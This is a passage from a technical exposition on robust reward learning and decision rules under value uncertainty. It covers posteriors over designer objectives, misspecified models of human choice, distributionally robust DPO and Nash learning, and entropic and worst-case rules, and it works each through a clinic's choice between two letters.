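where $\tilde\phi$ describes the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment, such as how much grass the robot crosses, and β is Alice's skill as a designer. She is more likely to write an objective if, in the surroundings she has in mind, it leads to behaviour she really wants. Those surroundings contain no lava, so a heavy penalty on lava fits what she wrote exactly as well as no penalty. The posterior is therefore narrow for grass and wide for lava.

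Computing the posterior exactly would mean working out how the robot would behave under every objective Alice might have written, so the researchers approximate it. One version treats her objective as equivalent to β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

The wide posterior was not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. The reward is linear in the weights, so only their average affects expected value, as with the clinic's letters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew sample weights from the posterior and had the robot choose the path that did best under the worst of them. Their best-known result combines a Bayesian posterior with a maximin rule. On simulated maps where 5 per cent of the ground was lava, these robots entered it much less often than robots that took the objective literally. The method worked less well when Alice had defined her objective through a classifier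 that could mistake lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They add that the method needs a prior that includes something close to the true objective, and that it assumes the designer's errors are independent. A later paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), relies more heavily on independence. The designer writes a separate objective for each environment, and the robot combines them as independent evidence about one true objective. If the designer forgets the same thing every time, the combined posterior will be too confident. More recently, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true objective as a random variable and the stated one as a proxy for it.

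### Influential priors and narrow posteriors

With 40 labels, the prior can determine which letter the clinic sends. Suppose its staff expect an even split and give that expectation the weight of $n$ earlier labels. The posterior mean is then $(28 + n/2)/(40 + n)$, which falls below 0.6 once $n$ exceeds 40. At $n = 50$ the mean is 0.59 and the clinic sends the tactful letter. If 280 of 400 patients had favoured candour, the same prior would give a mean of 0.68, and the clinic would send the blunt letter. The clinic can check whether its choice depends on the prior by repeating the calculation with several priors that its staff find reasonable.

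More labels don't weaken the prior on points they carry no information about, as with Alice's lava. The same can happen with observed decisions, as Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. In their example, a doctor treats a patient for a heart attack when its probability exceeds some threshold $c$, which reflects how bad she thinks a needless treatment is compared with a missed heart attack. If every case is clear-cut, doctors with very different thresholds make identical decisions, and an observer's posterior for $c$ does not move from the prior. If uncertain cases are common, the number of decisions needed to locate $c$ to within ε is proportional to $1/(p_c\,\varepsilon)$, where $p_c$ is the density of cases near the threshold. Hard questions therefore reveal more about values than easy ones, although raters also make more mistakes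 on them.

A posterior can also be too narrow because the labels are less independent than the model assumes. Suppose the clinic's 40 labels came from a few patients who answered repeatedly, and carry only as much information as ten independent labels, seven of them for candour. The correct posterior is then Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 0.67 and a 30 per cent chance that the tactful letter is better. The clinic still sends the blunt letter, but the value of perfect information rises from 0.04 points to 0.28, so it has much more reason to ask other patients first.

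### Wrong models of human choice

A wrong model of how people choose is harder to recover from, because more data can make the posterior more confident in the wrong answer. With $n$ labels, the logarithm of the posterior divided by $n$ approaches, up to a constant,

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\log P(y \mid w)$$

where $q(y)$ is how often raters actually give label $y$ and $P(y \mid w)$ is how often the model predicts it. The posterior therefore gathers around the $w$ whose predictions come closest to the actual labels, even if that $w$ is not the truth. Take the earlier case in which a shared bias raises the labels from a true 58 per cent to 70. After 40 labels the clinic gives about a one in ten chance to the true state of affairs, that fewer than 60 per cent of patients want candour. After 400 labels with the same 70 per cent share, it gives that less than one chance in ten thousand.

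Sometimes no set of scores fits the labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs four answers, $a$ to $d$, where raters prefer $b$ to $d$, $d$ to $c$ and $c$ to $b$, a cycle that no Bradley–Terry model can represent. In comparisons between the pair $a$, $b$ and the pair $c$, $d$, the weighted average of the log-odds favours the first pair, yet the best-fitting model gives that pair the lower average score, even with unlimited data. In general, the fitted scores rank options as a Borda count would, by how often they win on average, a result that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits to earlier work. The ranking can therefore depend on which other options the raters saw.

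Research on inferring values from actions has measured the harm from wrong assumptions about behaviour most thoroughly. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards twice, once with the right model of the bias and once on the standard assumption that people are roughly rational but noisy. The wrong assumption harmed the inference far more than the differences between the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she cannot see a larger one further off. An observer who assumes she can see both concludes that she values the small reward almost as much as the large one.

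Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the assumed model of the person causes only a small error in the inferred values. They studied the single best-fitting estimate rather than a full posterior, but the two usually agree when there is plenty of data. Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, for any dataset and any model, the person's true behaviour can be almost identical to the model and the inferred values still be badly wrong. The proof uses behaviour that differs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider too contrived to be likely in practice.

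Their second theorem gives a guarantee under an extra condition, strong log-concavity with constant $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{KL}(\text{true behaviour} \,\|\, \text{assumed behaviour})\bigr]$$

The left side is the squared error in the inferred values, and the right side is a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, averaged over the situations the person meets. Roughly, the condition requires that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition.

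They then tested the relationship in simulations. In small grid worlds, simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and the learner did not know this. The error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the error in the learner's model of human behaviour. The pattern was similar for a simulated player who was still learning a moon-landing game. This case is important because earlier methods that allow for human error assume that behaviour stays fixed over time, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). Finally, ten real people played the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled play and used it as the true human behaviour. As they moved the learner's model towards it, the learner inferred the position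 of the landing pad more accurately. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each task had only one unknown number and the range of models included the right one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between rewards, which can be tiny even when two rewards rank every course of action in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's measure is zero only when the rankings agree, and they require the inferred reward to be close to the true one whatever the true one is. By that standard, they find that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

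The two papers are compatible because Skalse and Abate study what can be guaranteed for every possible reward, while Hong and colleagues report experiments on a few tasks. Both papers concern actions rather than pairwise labels. For labels, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a bound on the error in the inferred reward when the learner has a faulty model of the situation. The bound includes a term for the faulty model, separate from sampling error, so collecting more labels is not enough to remove that term.

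The clinic can include the bias in its model by treating $b$ as unknown, with a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation for $w$ then rises from 0.07 to about 0.12, and the chance that the tactful letter is better rises to nearly one in four. More labels cannot bring the standard deviation much below 0.10, because labels alone cannot separate $w$ from $b$. But the mean remains 0.69, so a clinic that maximises expected value still sends the blunt letter. It would change its choice only if it expected the labels to overstate the demand for candour by more than 9 points.

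## Acting on the worst case in a neighbourhood

The clinic's doubts about shared bias widened its posterior without changing its letter. The width matters under maximin, so the clinic has to specify which errors to guard against. It decides what might differ from the estimate, chooses a measure of distance, sets the radius and solves the max-min problem. Researchers often describe the last step as a game against an imaginary adversary who sees the chosen option and then picks the values in the neighbourhood that make that option do worst.

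Published methods differ mainly in whether they let the adversary change the utility function, the whole collection of comparisons, or only the probability that people prefer one option to another.

### Changing the utility function

Armbruster and Delage's *Decision Making under Uncertainty when Preference Information is Incomplete* applies maximin to all the utility functions that fit what a person has said. This method is an example of *preference robust optimisation*.

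Suppose a doctor is choosing a treatment and doesn't know how much the patient values 5 or 10 more years of life compared with 20. The doctor sets the utility of no years at 0 and of 20 years at 1, and calls the unknown utilities of 5 and 10 years $x$ and $y$. If more years are never worse and the patient dislikes risk, each extra year adds no more than the one before:

$$\frac{x}{5} \;\ge\; \frac{y-x}{5} \;\ge\; \frac{1-y}{10} \;\ge\; 0$$

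The patient then says she prefers an even chance of 5 or 10 years to a 60 per cent chance of 20 years and a 40 per cent chance of none. Her answer adds the inequality $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 y \ge 0.6$. The pairs $(x, y)$ that satisfy all the conditions form a quadrilateral with corners at (0.4, 0.8), (0.52, 0.68), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1).

A treatment's expected utility is a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ plus a constant, so its lowest value over the region occurs at a corner. Because the constraints are also linear, finding that value is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns. The lowest utility of five certain years is 0.4, at the first corner, and that of ten certain years is 0.68, at the second, so the worst utility function differs between options. A 70 per cent chance of 20 years is worth 0.7 whatever $x$ and $y$ are, which is higher than both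 minimums, so the doctor chooses it. If the patient adds that she would take ten certain years over a 75 per cent chance of 20, then $y$ is at least 0.75 and the doctor chooses the ten years.

The result depends on which two utilities the doctor fixed. If the doctor had instead given ten years a utility of 1 and left the utility of 20 years open, then before the patient's second answer the ten years would have scored 1 and the gamble at worst 0.7. Maximin would then have chosen the ten years from the same information. This is the problem of the missing zero again, but it now also involves the unit of the scale.

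When there are too many options to check one by one, as with ways of dividing money between investments, the analyst can replace the adversary's minimising linear program with its dual, a maximising program with the same value. This leaves a single maximisation to solve. *Preference robust optimization for quasi-concave choice functions* (Wu, Haskell and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant by Hu and Mehrotra (2015) that also sets upper and lower limits on the utility function and on its slope at chosen points. The variant joins the points with straight lines, which again produces a linear program. Wu and colleagues drop the assumption that people maximise expected utility and require only that people like more of each good and prefer diversified options. They find the worst case by solving a sequence of linear programs.

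Outcomes with several attributes, such as length and quality of life, make the shape conditions harder to state. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* that, with two attributes, a person may dislike risk without having a concave utility function. Their condition is that she prefers a coin toss between the two mixed outcomes (long life in poor health, short life in good health) to a coin toss between the best of both and the worst of both. They divide the range of outcomes into triangles and treat utility as linear on each, so the adversary's problem remains a linear program. With more attributes, they use a slower method in which some variables must be whole numbers.

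This kind of neighbourhood has no radius. It starts large and shrinks with each answer, which suits a careful interview with one person but does not allow for mistakes. Someone who makes mistakes on 10 per cent of questions has an 88 per cent chance of making at least one in 20 answers. Contradictory answers can leave no utility function in the set, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues assume that this has not happened. A mistake that contradicts no other answer may be more harmful, since it can exclude the true utility function without warning. The analyst can loosen the inequalities to allow for small errors, but deciding how much to loosen them is the same as setting a radius.

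### Changing the whole dataset

Someone training a language model usually has hundreds of thousands of comparisons from many raters, which will not all fit one utility function. Methods from *distributionally robust optimisation* therefore start from the distribution of the data and let the adversary change it within a limit. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, fit a reward model $r$ by solving

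$$\min_r \; \max_{D:\; d(D,\, D_0) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[-\log \sigma\bigl(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $D_0$ is the distribution of the training data, $y^+$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y^-$ is the other one and ρ is the radius. The term in square brackets is a loss, which is small when the model scores the preferred answer much higher. The order is min-max, as in Wald's rule, because the formula counts losses.

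The distance $d$ determines what the adversary can do. *Total variation* is the share of probability that moves from some comparisons to others. The *Kullback–Leibler* (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. It is infinite for any distribution that includes comparisons absent from the data, so within a KL ball the adversary can only reweight existing comparisons. *Wasserstein* distance multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves, so the adversary can introduce new comparisons as long as they resemble old ones. Mandal and colleagues use total variation and mention concurrent work on DPO that uses the other two.

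Mandal and colleagues' algorithm takes a small batch of comparisons, finds the weights that make the average loss as high as the radius allows, and adjusts the model using those weights. Suppose four comparisons have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.6, an average of 0.7. At a radius of 0.25, the algorithm moves all the weight from the best-fitted comparison to the worst-fitted one, which raises the average to 1.05, and the model then learns mostly from the comparison it gets wrong. Once they have a reward model, they train the language model in a similar way, maximising its reward under the worst mixture of prompts within the radius.

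For reward models that are weighted sums of features, the algorithm provably comes within ε of the best worst-case loss after a number of samples proportional to about $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving the error bound therefore requires about 16 times as many samples. The theorem does not establish whether the radius covers the changes that users will bring.

Kim and colleagues object that this adversary is too powerful. It can concentrate on prompts and answers that would hardly ever occur, and the learner then performs worse on ordinary data because it is guarding against those cases. Kim and colleagues also argue that more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and answers, because developers control how they collect that data, though they doubt it will remove uncertainty about preferences. This second argument is convincing for developers who know what users will ask. It is weaker for the problem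 that Mandal and colleagues set out to solve, in which users' requests differ from the training prompts, because collecting more of the old prompts would not help.

### Changing only the preference probabilities

Kim and colleagues hold the prompts and answers fixed and let the adversary change only how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. They call the method DPO-PRO, for DPO with preference robustness. For each pair it needs an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first answer. If $\ell_1$ is the model's loss when the label favours the first answer and $\ell_{-1}$ its loss when the label favours the second, the adversary chooses $p$ to maximise

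$$p\,\ell_1 + (1-p)\,\ell_{-1} \;=\; \ell_{-1} + p\,(\ell_1 - \ell_{-1})$$

The distance is the *chi-squared divergence*, which adds up the squared change in each outcome's probability divided by its original probability:

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q} + \frac{(p-q)^2}{1-q} \;=\; \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \;\le\; \rho$$

Rearranging gives $|p-q| \le \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$. The loss is a straight line in $p$, so the worst $p$ lies at one end of this range:

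$$\hat p = \begin{cases} \min\{1,\; q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } \ell_1 \ge \ell_{-1} \\ \max\{0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } \ell_1 < \ell_{-1} \end{cases}$$

If the model favours the first answer, $\ell_1$ is the smaller loss, so the adversary lowers the probability. The adversary always shifts probability away from the answer the model currently favours. Training barely slows down, because each pair needs only one square root, whereas a KL ball would need a short numerical search.

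In the same formula, the clinic's estimate of $q = 0.7$ makes the product $q(1-q)$ equal to 0.21. With a radius of 0.03, the share who want candour can fall by 0.08, to 0.62. The blunt letter then scores 6.2 at worst, and the clinic sends it. With a radius of 0.1, the share can fall to 0.555. The blunt letter then scores 5.55 at worst, so the clinic sends the tactful one.

In DPO the adversary weakens the preferences the model learns. The two losses differ by the gap between the model's implicit scores for the two answers. The robust loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ times the size of that gap, apart from the clipping at 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues interpret the added term as a penalty on confidence where raters are divided. For a pair with $q = 0.7$ that the model could fit on its own, ordinary DPO would learn a gap of 0.85, while the robust version would learn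 0.49 at a radius of 0.03 and 0.22 at 0.1. At a radius above about 0.19, the range includes one half and the model would learn no preference.

The clinic changes its letter at a radius of 0.048, long before that point. Its scores measure how much better each letter is for each kind of patient. DPO-PRO instead protects the fit to the labels, and a good worst-case fit does not ensure a good worst-case result for people. DPO-PRO's loss has the advantage of depending only on the gaps between scores, so nobody has to choose a zero point.

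DPO-PRO gives no protection when a pair has only one label, even though a single vote is weak evidence. In that case $q$ is 0 or 1, so $q(1-q)$ is 0 and the adversary cannot change $q$ at any radius. The chi-squared formula would divide by zero here, so Kim and colleagues multiply it out. The range depends only on $q$ and the radius, so 3 votes out of 4 give the same range as 300 out of 400 unless the developer changes the radius.

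One remedy is to collect several votes per pair, or to ask an AI judge several times and average its answers, although the judge's biases would then pass into $q$. Another is to replace a label of 1 with $1 - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a radius of 0.1, the probability can fall from 0.9 to about 0.81. Every pair then gets the same allowance, so the method no longer distinguishes clear preferences from doubtful ones.

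A different distance avoids the problem. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, put a total-variation ball around the label itself, and their robust loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}} \ell$$

At a radius of 0.1, the adversary can treat even a single clear label as having a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The method also covers rankings of several answers. Five answers have 120 possible rankings, but Wu and colleagues prove that the worst one is always the reverse of the model's current ranking, so the learner only has to sort the scores to find it.

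### A worst-case competitor and a shared budget

All the training methods so far assume that hidden scores explain people's choices, an assumption that fails when preferences form a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback instead uses the probabilities $p_{ij}$ that people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$ to find a policy (a set of probabilities for giving each answer) that does well against any competing policy. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting system applies to both policies.

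The method treats the preference probabilities as known. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, point out that a policy may then rely on majorities too slim to distinguish from noise. They choose the policy π by solving

$$\max_\pi \; \min_\nu \; \min_{p \in N} \; J(\pi, \nu, p), \qquad N = \Bigl\{p : \sum_{i<j} D_{KL}\bigl(p_{ij} \,\|\, p^*_{ij}\bigr) \le \rho \Bigr\}$$

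where ν is the competitor's policy, $p^*$ holds the estimated probabilities and $J$ is the policy's win rate adjusted for the penalties. The adversary chooses both the competitor and the preferences.

In DPO-PRO each pair has its own allowance, so all the preferences can take their worst-case values at once. Here the pairs share one budget, so changing one preference leaves less for the rest. Lowering a 52 per cent preference to an even split uses 0.0008 of the budget, while doing the same to a 75 per cent preference uses 0.14. The adversary will therefore tend to change the preferences where the evidence is most evenly balanced.

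The shared budget and the choice of competitor make the problem hard to solve. The win rate multiplies the competitor's probabilities by the preference probabilities, so the worst-case choice of each depends on the other. If the competitor always replies optimally, the policy's value is a concave function of the preferences, shaped like a dome. Its lowest points are at the edge, where there may be many separate low points, and a method that moves steadily downhill can stop at one that is not the lowest. Minimising a concave function over a convex set is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases.

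Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier proxy game instead. They replace the fixed limit on divergence with a penalty of γ per unit, so the adversary can exceed the old limit but is penalised for it. The learner's side sets the policy and γ, and the adversary's side sets the competitor and the preferences. If the lowest permitted value of γ, $\gamma_{\min}$, is high enough, the game has no false minima, and an algorithm that adjusts all four together converges.

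The proxy's value for a policy exceeds the policy's true worst-case value by at most δ, a small number that comes from keeping the preference probabilities away from 0 and 1. Subtracting δ from the proxy's value therefore gives a lower bound on the true worst-case value. After $T$ steps, the worst-case value of the learner's policy falls short of the best achievable by at most $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ plus an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

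The term $\rho\gamma_{\min}$ can be large. The proof requires $\gamma_{\min}$ to be at least $1/(4\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting system. With a radius $\rho$ of 0.1 and $\tau$ at 0.05, the permitted gap is at least 0.5, and win rates range only from 0 to 1. Without an additional condition that removes the term, the theorem guarantees little at such settings.

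In practice the method did better than the theorem requires. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 60 artificial games with three answers each, small enough that they could compute the best possible worst-case value at a radius of 0.2. Ordinary Nash learning finished about 0.032 below that value, and robust training 0.0014 below. This version of the training solved the adversary's problem exactly, so the guarantees do not cover it. Ahmed and colleagues also trained language models to summarise posts, and used three models that had taken no part in training to judge the results. In five of six comparisons, the judges preferred the robust summaries 58 to 73 per cent of the time, and the sixth was a tie. The researchers state that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

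### Setting the radius

A radius means nothing without its distance. For the clinic's single yes-or-no question, the same neighbourhood, reaching down to 60 per cent, has a different radius under each measure:

| Distance from q = 0.7 | Break-even radius |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | 0.048 |
| KL | 0.023 |

When sampling is the only source of uncertainty, the radius can be calculated from the number of labels. An estimate from $n$ independent labels has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, so a chi-squared radius of $z^2/n$ covers $z$ standard errors on each side. Two standard errors give roughly 95 per cent confidence. With 40 labels, the radius is then 0.1 and the clinic sends the tactful letter. With 400 labels and the same share, the radius is 0.01, the range stops at 65 per cent and the clinic sends the blunt letter. The decision changes at 84 labels.

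The calculation is harder with many pairs. If a developer gives each of a thousand pairs a 95 per cent range, about 50 of the true probabilities will lie outside their ranges, so a guarantee for all of them needs wider ranges or a shared budget. For eight answers, which make 28 pairs, and 100 labels per pair, a standard large-sample approximation gives a shared KL budget of about 0.21. This budget limits only the total deviation across pairs, so if all of it went to one pair, that preference could move from 70 per cent to 39 per cent, much further than the pair's own 95 per cent range of plus or minus 9 points.

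A radius based on confidence shrinks as labels accumulate, whether or not they are biased. In the earlier example of shared bias, the range with 400 labels runs from 65 to 75 per cent and misses the true share of 58 per cent. The clinic could widen the range by a fixed allowance for bias. If it allows 10 points or more, the range always extends below 60 per cent, and maximin selects the tactful letter however many labels favour candour.

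Developers can also choose the radius by validation, training at several radii and keeping the one that performs best on other data. In a later version of *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the best radius for robust DPO was 0.8 on one outside test and 0.4 on another, while for the full RLHF procedure it was 0.1 on both. Those radii were identified from the test results themselves, so a developer who must choose beforehand can expect smaller gains. The validation data also need to contain the kind of error the developer fears. If the clinic sets aside some of its own patients' answers, they will have the same bias as the rest and make a small radius look safe.

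The remaining option is to use judgement, and Ahmed and colleagues say that experts or users will generally choose the radius. The clinic must decide whether its survey could plausibly be off by 10 points, and the tests described earlier give it some evidence.

### What the guarantee covers

Let $a_r$ be the option that maximin selects and $V$ its worst score in the neighbourhood $N$. If the true values $w^*$ are in $N$, then

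$$u(a_r, w^*) \;\ge\; \min_{w \in N} u(a_r, w) \;=\; V$$

and no other option has a higher guaranteed minimum. The guarantee needs no probabilities within the neighbourhood. It doesn't promise that $a_r$ is the best option under the true values, or even a good one if $V$ is low. When $N$ is a 95 per cent confidence set, the guarantee holds with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the statistical model behind the set is right.

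The inequality no longer applies if the truth lies outside $N$. With a radius of 0.05 on the share itself, the clinic sends the blunt letter, which scores at least 6.5 if the true share is within that radius. If the true share is 0.58, the letter scores 5.8. The shortfall is modest because the score falls steadily, by 0.1 for each percentage point. Where results can change abruptly, the outcome just outside the neighbourhood could be much worse than any outcome inside it.

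A larger radius helps only if the neighbourhood extends in the right direction. The doctor's set of utility functions excludes patients who enjoy risk, and asking more questions would never add them. Similarly, a ball around the preference probabilities for recorded pairs does not cover kinds of answers that no rater has seen. Maximin can therefore suffer from misspecification, just as a posterior can.

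### The price of robustness

The *price of robustness* is what a decision-maker gives up, when the estimate is right, by guarding against its being wrong:

$$\text{price}(r) \;=\; \max_a u(a, \hat w) \;-\; u(a_r, \hat w)$$

For the clinic, the price of robustness is zero up to the break-even radius and 1 point above it. In return for that point, the clinic gains a point if the true share is 0.5. When options vary continuously, as investments do, the price usually rises gradually with the radius.

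An excessive radius can make a model nearly useless. The later version of Mandal and colleagues' paper reports the accuracy of reward models on RewardBench, a test of whether a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. They trained the models on 400,000 comparisons and varied the total-variation radius:

| Radius | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 |
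| 0.2 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 |

The gain at 0.2 is about the size of the standard errors, so it may be chance, but the loss at higher radii is clear. At a radius of 1, the adversary can put all the weight in each batch on the comparison that the model fits worst, and the model is no better than guessing. These figures do not measure exactly how much accuracy is lost by guarding against the worst case, because RewardBench differs from the training data. On held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data, robust DPO's accuracy rose from 60.9 to 64.5 per cent as the radius grew, perhaps because the adversary also reduces overfitting.

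Kim and colleagues' tests without added noise come closer to the definition. On a general dataset of AI answers, an AI judge chose the ordinary DPO model's answers over the dataset's preferred answers 43.8 per cent of the time. DPO-PRO's rate fell from 43.2 per cent at a radius of 0.008 to 40.3 per cent at 0.1. When a reward model was the judge instead, DPO-PRO scored above ordinary DPO at the two smaller radii and below it only at the largest, so the measured loss from robustness depends on the judge.

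Robustness lowered the win rate much more in a task based on a nonprofit's phone service for mothers. A language model turned instructions, such as favouring young, low-income mothers, into scoring rules for allocating health workers' calls. With no added noise, ordinary DPO won 55 per cent of comparisons with the training examples, and DPO-PRO at a radius of 0.1 won 35 per cent.

Ahmed and colleagues found a similar drawback in their artificial games. Policies trained at a radius of 0.4 had lower worst-case values than policies from ordinary Nash learning when the preferences could move only 0.05 or 0.1 from the estimate. At 0.05, they did worse in all 60 games.

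## Rules between the two, and the arguments over them

With the clinic's letters, expected value ignores the width of the posterior, and maximin ignores how unlikely the bad cases are. Several rules between these extremes give unfavourable values more weight than their probability warrants, without letting the worst value alone determine the choice. Economists have argued for decades about whether a rational person can follow such rules.

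### A worst case with a charge for pessimism

In maximin, the imaginary adversary moves freely inside the neighbourhood and can't leave it. Hahami and colleagues derive a softer rule for the case in which an answer's reward is uncertain. Their adversary may replace the posterior distribution $p$ of the reward $r$ with another distribution $Q$, but pays a charge of β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The answer's cautious score is

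$$\min_Q \bigl\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \bigr\}$$

Suppose the reward can take the values $r_i$ with probabilities $p_i$, and the adversary picks new probabilities $q_i$ that add up to 1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every $q_i$ equals the same constant λ:

$$r_i + \beta \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} + \beta = \lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-r_i/\beta}}{Z}, \quad Z = \sum_j p_j\, e^{-r_j/\beta}$$

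The adversary therefore shifts probability towards low rewards. Taking the logarithm of $q_i/p_i$ and averaging shows that the charge equals $-\mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \beta\log Z$. When we add the expected reward, it cancels, which leaves the *entropic rule*:

$$\text{score} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr]$$

If eight of ten reward models score an answer at 8 and the other two score it at 2, the mean is 6.8. At β = 5, the adversary raises the combined weight on the two low scores from 20 to 45 per cent. The average score under those weights is about 5.3, and the penalty for changing the weights adds about 0.8, for a total of 6.09.

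| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores (%) | Entropic rule | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20 | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| 5 | 45 | 6.09 | 6.22 |
| 1 | 99 | 3.60 | 3.92 |
| 0.5 | Over 99.9 | 2.80 | 1.04 |
| Close to 0 | 100 | 2.00 | No lower limit |

The entropic rule returns the mean score when the penalty β is high and the lowest score when β is near zero. If all ten models score a rival answer 6, a developer who uses the mean picks the disputed answer, while one who uses the entropic rule picks the rival once β falls below about 4.5.

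Coste and colleagues (2024) proposed three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the mean and the minimum are the limits of the entropic rule and that the variance penalty approximates it. The approximation is exact when the posterior is Gaussian. The ten scores above are far from Gaussian, and at β = 0.5 the approximation gives 1.04, which is lower than any model's score, so no weighting of the models could justify it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to estimate much about the shape of a distribution beyond its mean and variance. A developer who follows this advice can still set the lowest model score as a floor for the result.

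Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting system, which saves tuning another number. They acknowledge that the two need not be equal. The choice is mainly a convenience, since how far a language model may move is a separate matter from how wrong its reward model may be.

They also derive an optimistic counterpart, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, and describe it as the Bayesian use of an uncertain reward model. At β = 1 it scores the disputed answer at 7.78, nearly a point above the mean of 6.8. The score is higher because they add an assumption that an answer counts as "optimal" with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, so high possible rewards dominate the average. Plain expected value gives just the mean, because RLHF's objective is linear in the reward.

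The pessimistic version is more closely connected to expected utility. The option with the highest entropic score also has the highest expected value of $-e^{-r/\beta}$, since taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking. Applying the rule to a single posterior therefore maximises expected utility, with a utility function that flattens as $r$ rises. The same choice can be described as caution about the model or as ordinary risk aversion.

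Because of this curvature, a wider posterior makes the clinic more cautious even if the mean stays the same. With the Beta(29, 13) posterior, the clinic switches to the tactful letter only if β is below about 0.3. Once it allows for an unknown bias with a standard deviation of 10 points, that threshold rises to between 0.8 and 0.9.

None of these rules corrects an error that all the reward models share. Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that taking the minimum can do worse than taking the mean when the models are few or closely correlated.

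*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* combines the two rules more directly, by maximising λ times the result under the best single reward model plus (1 − λ) times the worst result over a set of models. The paper argues against using the worst case alone because it tends to give mediocre results everywhere and depends heavily on which models are in the set. With a radius of 0.2, the blunt letter scores 7 at the estimate and 5 at worst, so the clinic sends it if λ is above 0.5. If λ is 0.4, the value the paper uses in a small artificial example, the clinic sends the tactful letter.

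The paper also takes its minimum over whole reward functions, while an ensemble usually takes it answer by answer. Suppose one model scores a system's answers to two prompts at 8 and 2, and another scores them at 2 and 8. Both models give a total of 10, but the answer-by-answer minimum gives 4, because it penalises the system for errors that could not all occur together.

### Averaging the worst part of the posterior

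*Conditional value at risk* is the average result over the worst share α of the posterior. When α is 1 it equals the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the minimum. For the ten reward models, the worst fifth averages 2 and the worst half averages 5.6. This rule also has an adversary, who can multiply the probability of any value by up to 1/α.

In the worst tenth of the Beta(29, 13) posterior, the share of patients who want candour is below about 0.6 and averages 0.56. The blunt letter therefore scores 5.6, and the clinic sends the tactful one. It would send the blunt letter only if it averaged over more than about the worst quarter.

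Delage and Li (2015), in *Minimizing risk exposure when the choice of a risk measure is ambiguous*, report that planners use conditional value at risk in fields from health care to energy, but that it is hard to check against data and too restrictive to express many people's attitudes to risk. They instead propose asking a person to compare risky payoffs, keeping every risk measure that fits the answers, and choosing the option that does best under the most pessimistic of those measures. If only one measure fits, the method applies it. If the answers rule out no measures, the set includes one that depends only on the worst possible outcome, and the method becomes maximin.

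Conditional value at risk, like a radius based on confidence, is a weak guard against bias. If 280 of 400 patients favour candour, the blunt letter averages about 6.6 over the worst tenth of the posterior, so the clinic sends it even if a shared bias has inflated that figure.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret measures each option against the best one available. Suppose the clinic considers every $w$ from 0.5 to 0.9. The best letter scores 6 at $w = 0.5$ and 9 at $w = 0.9$.

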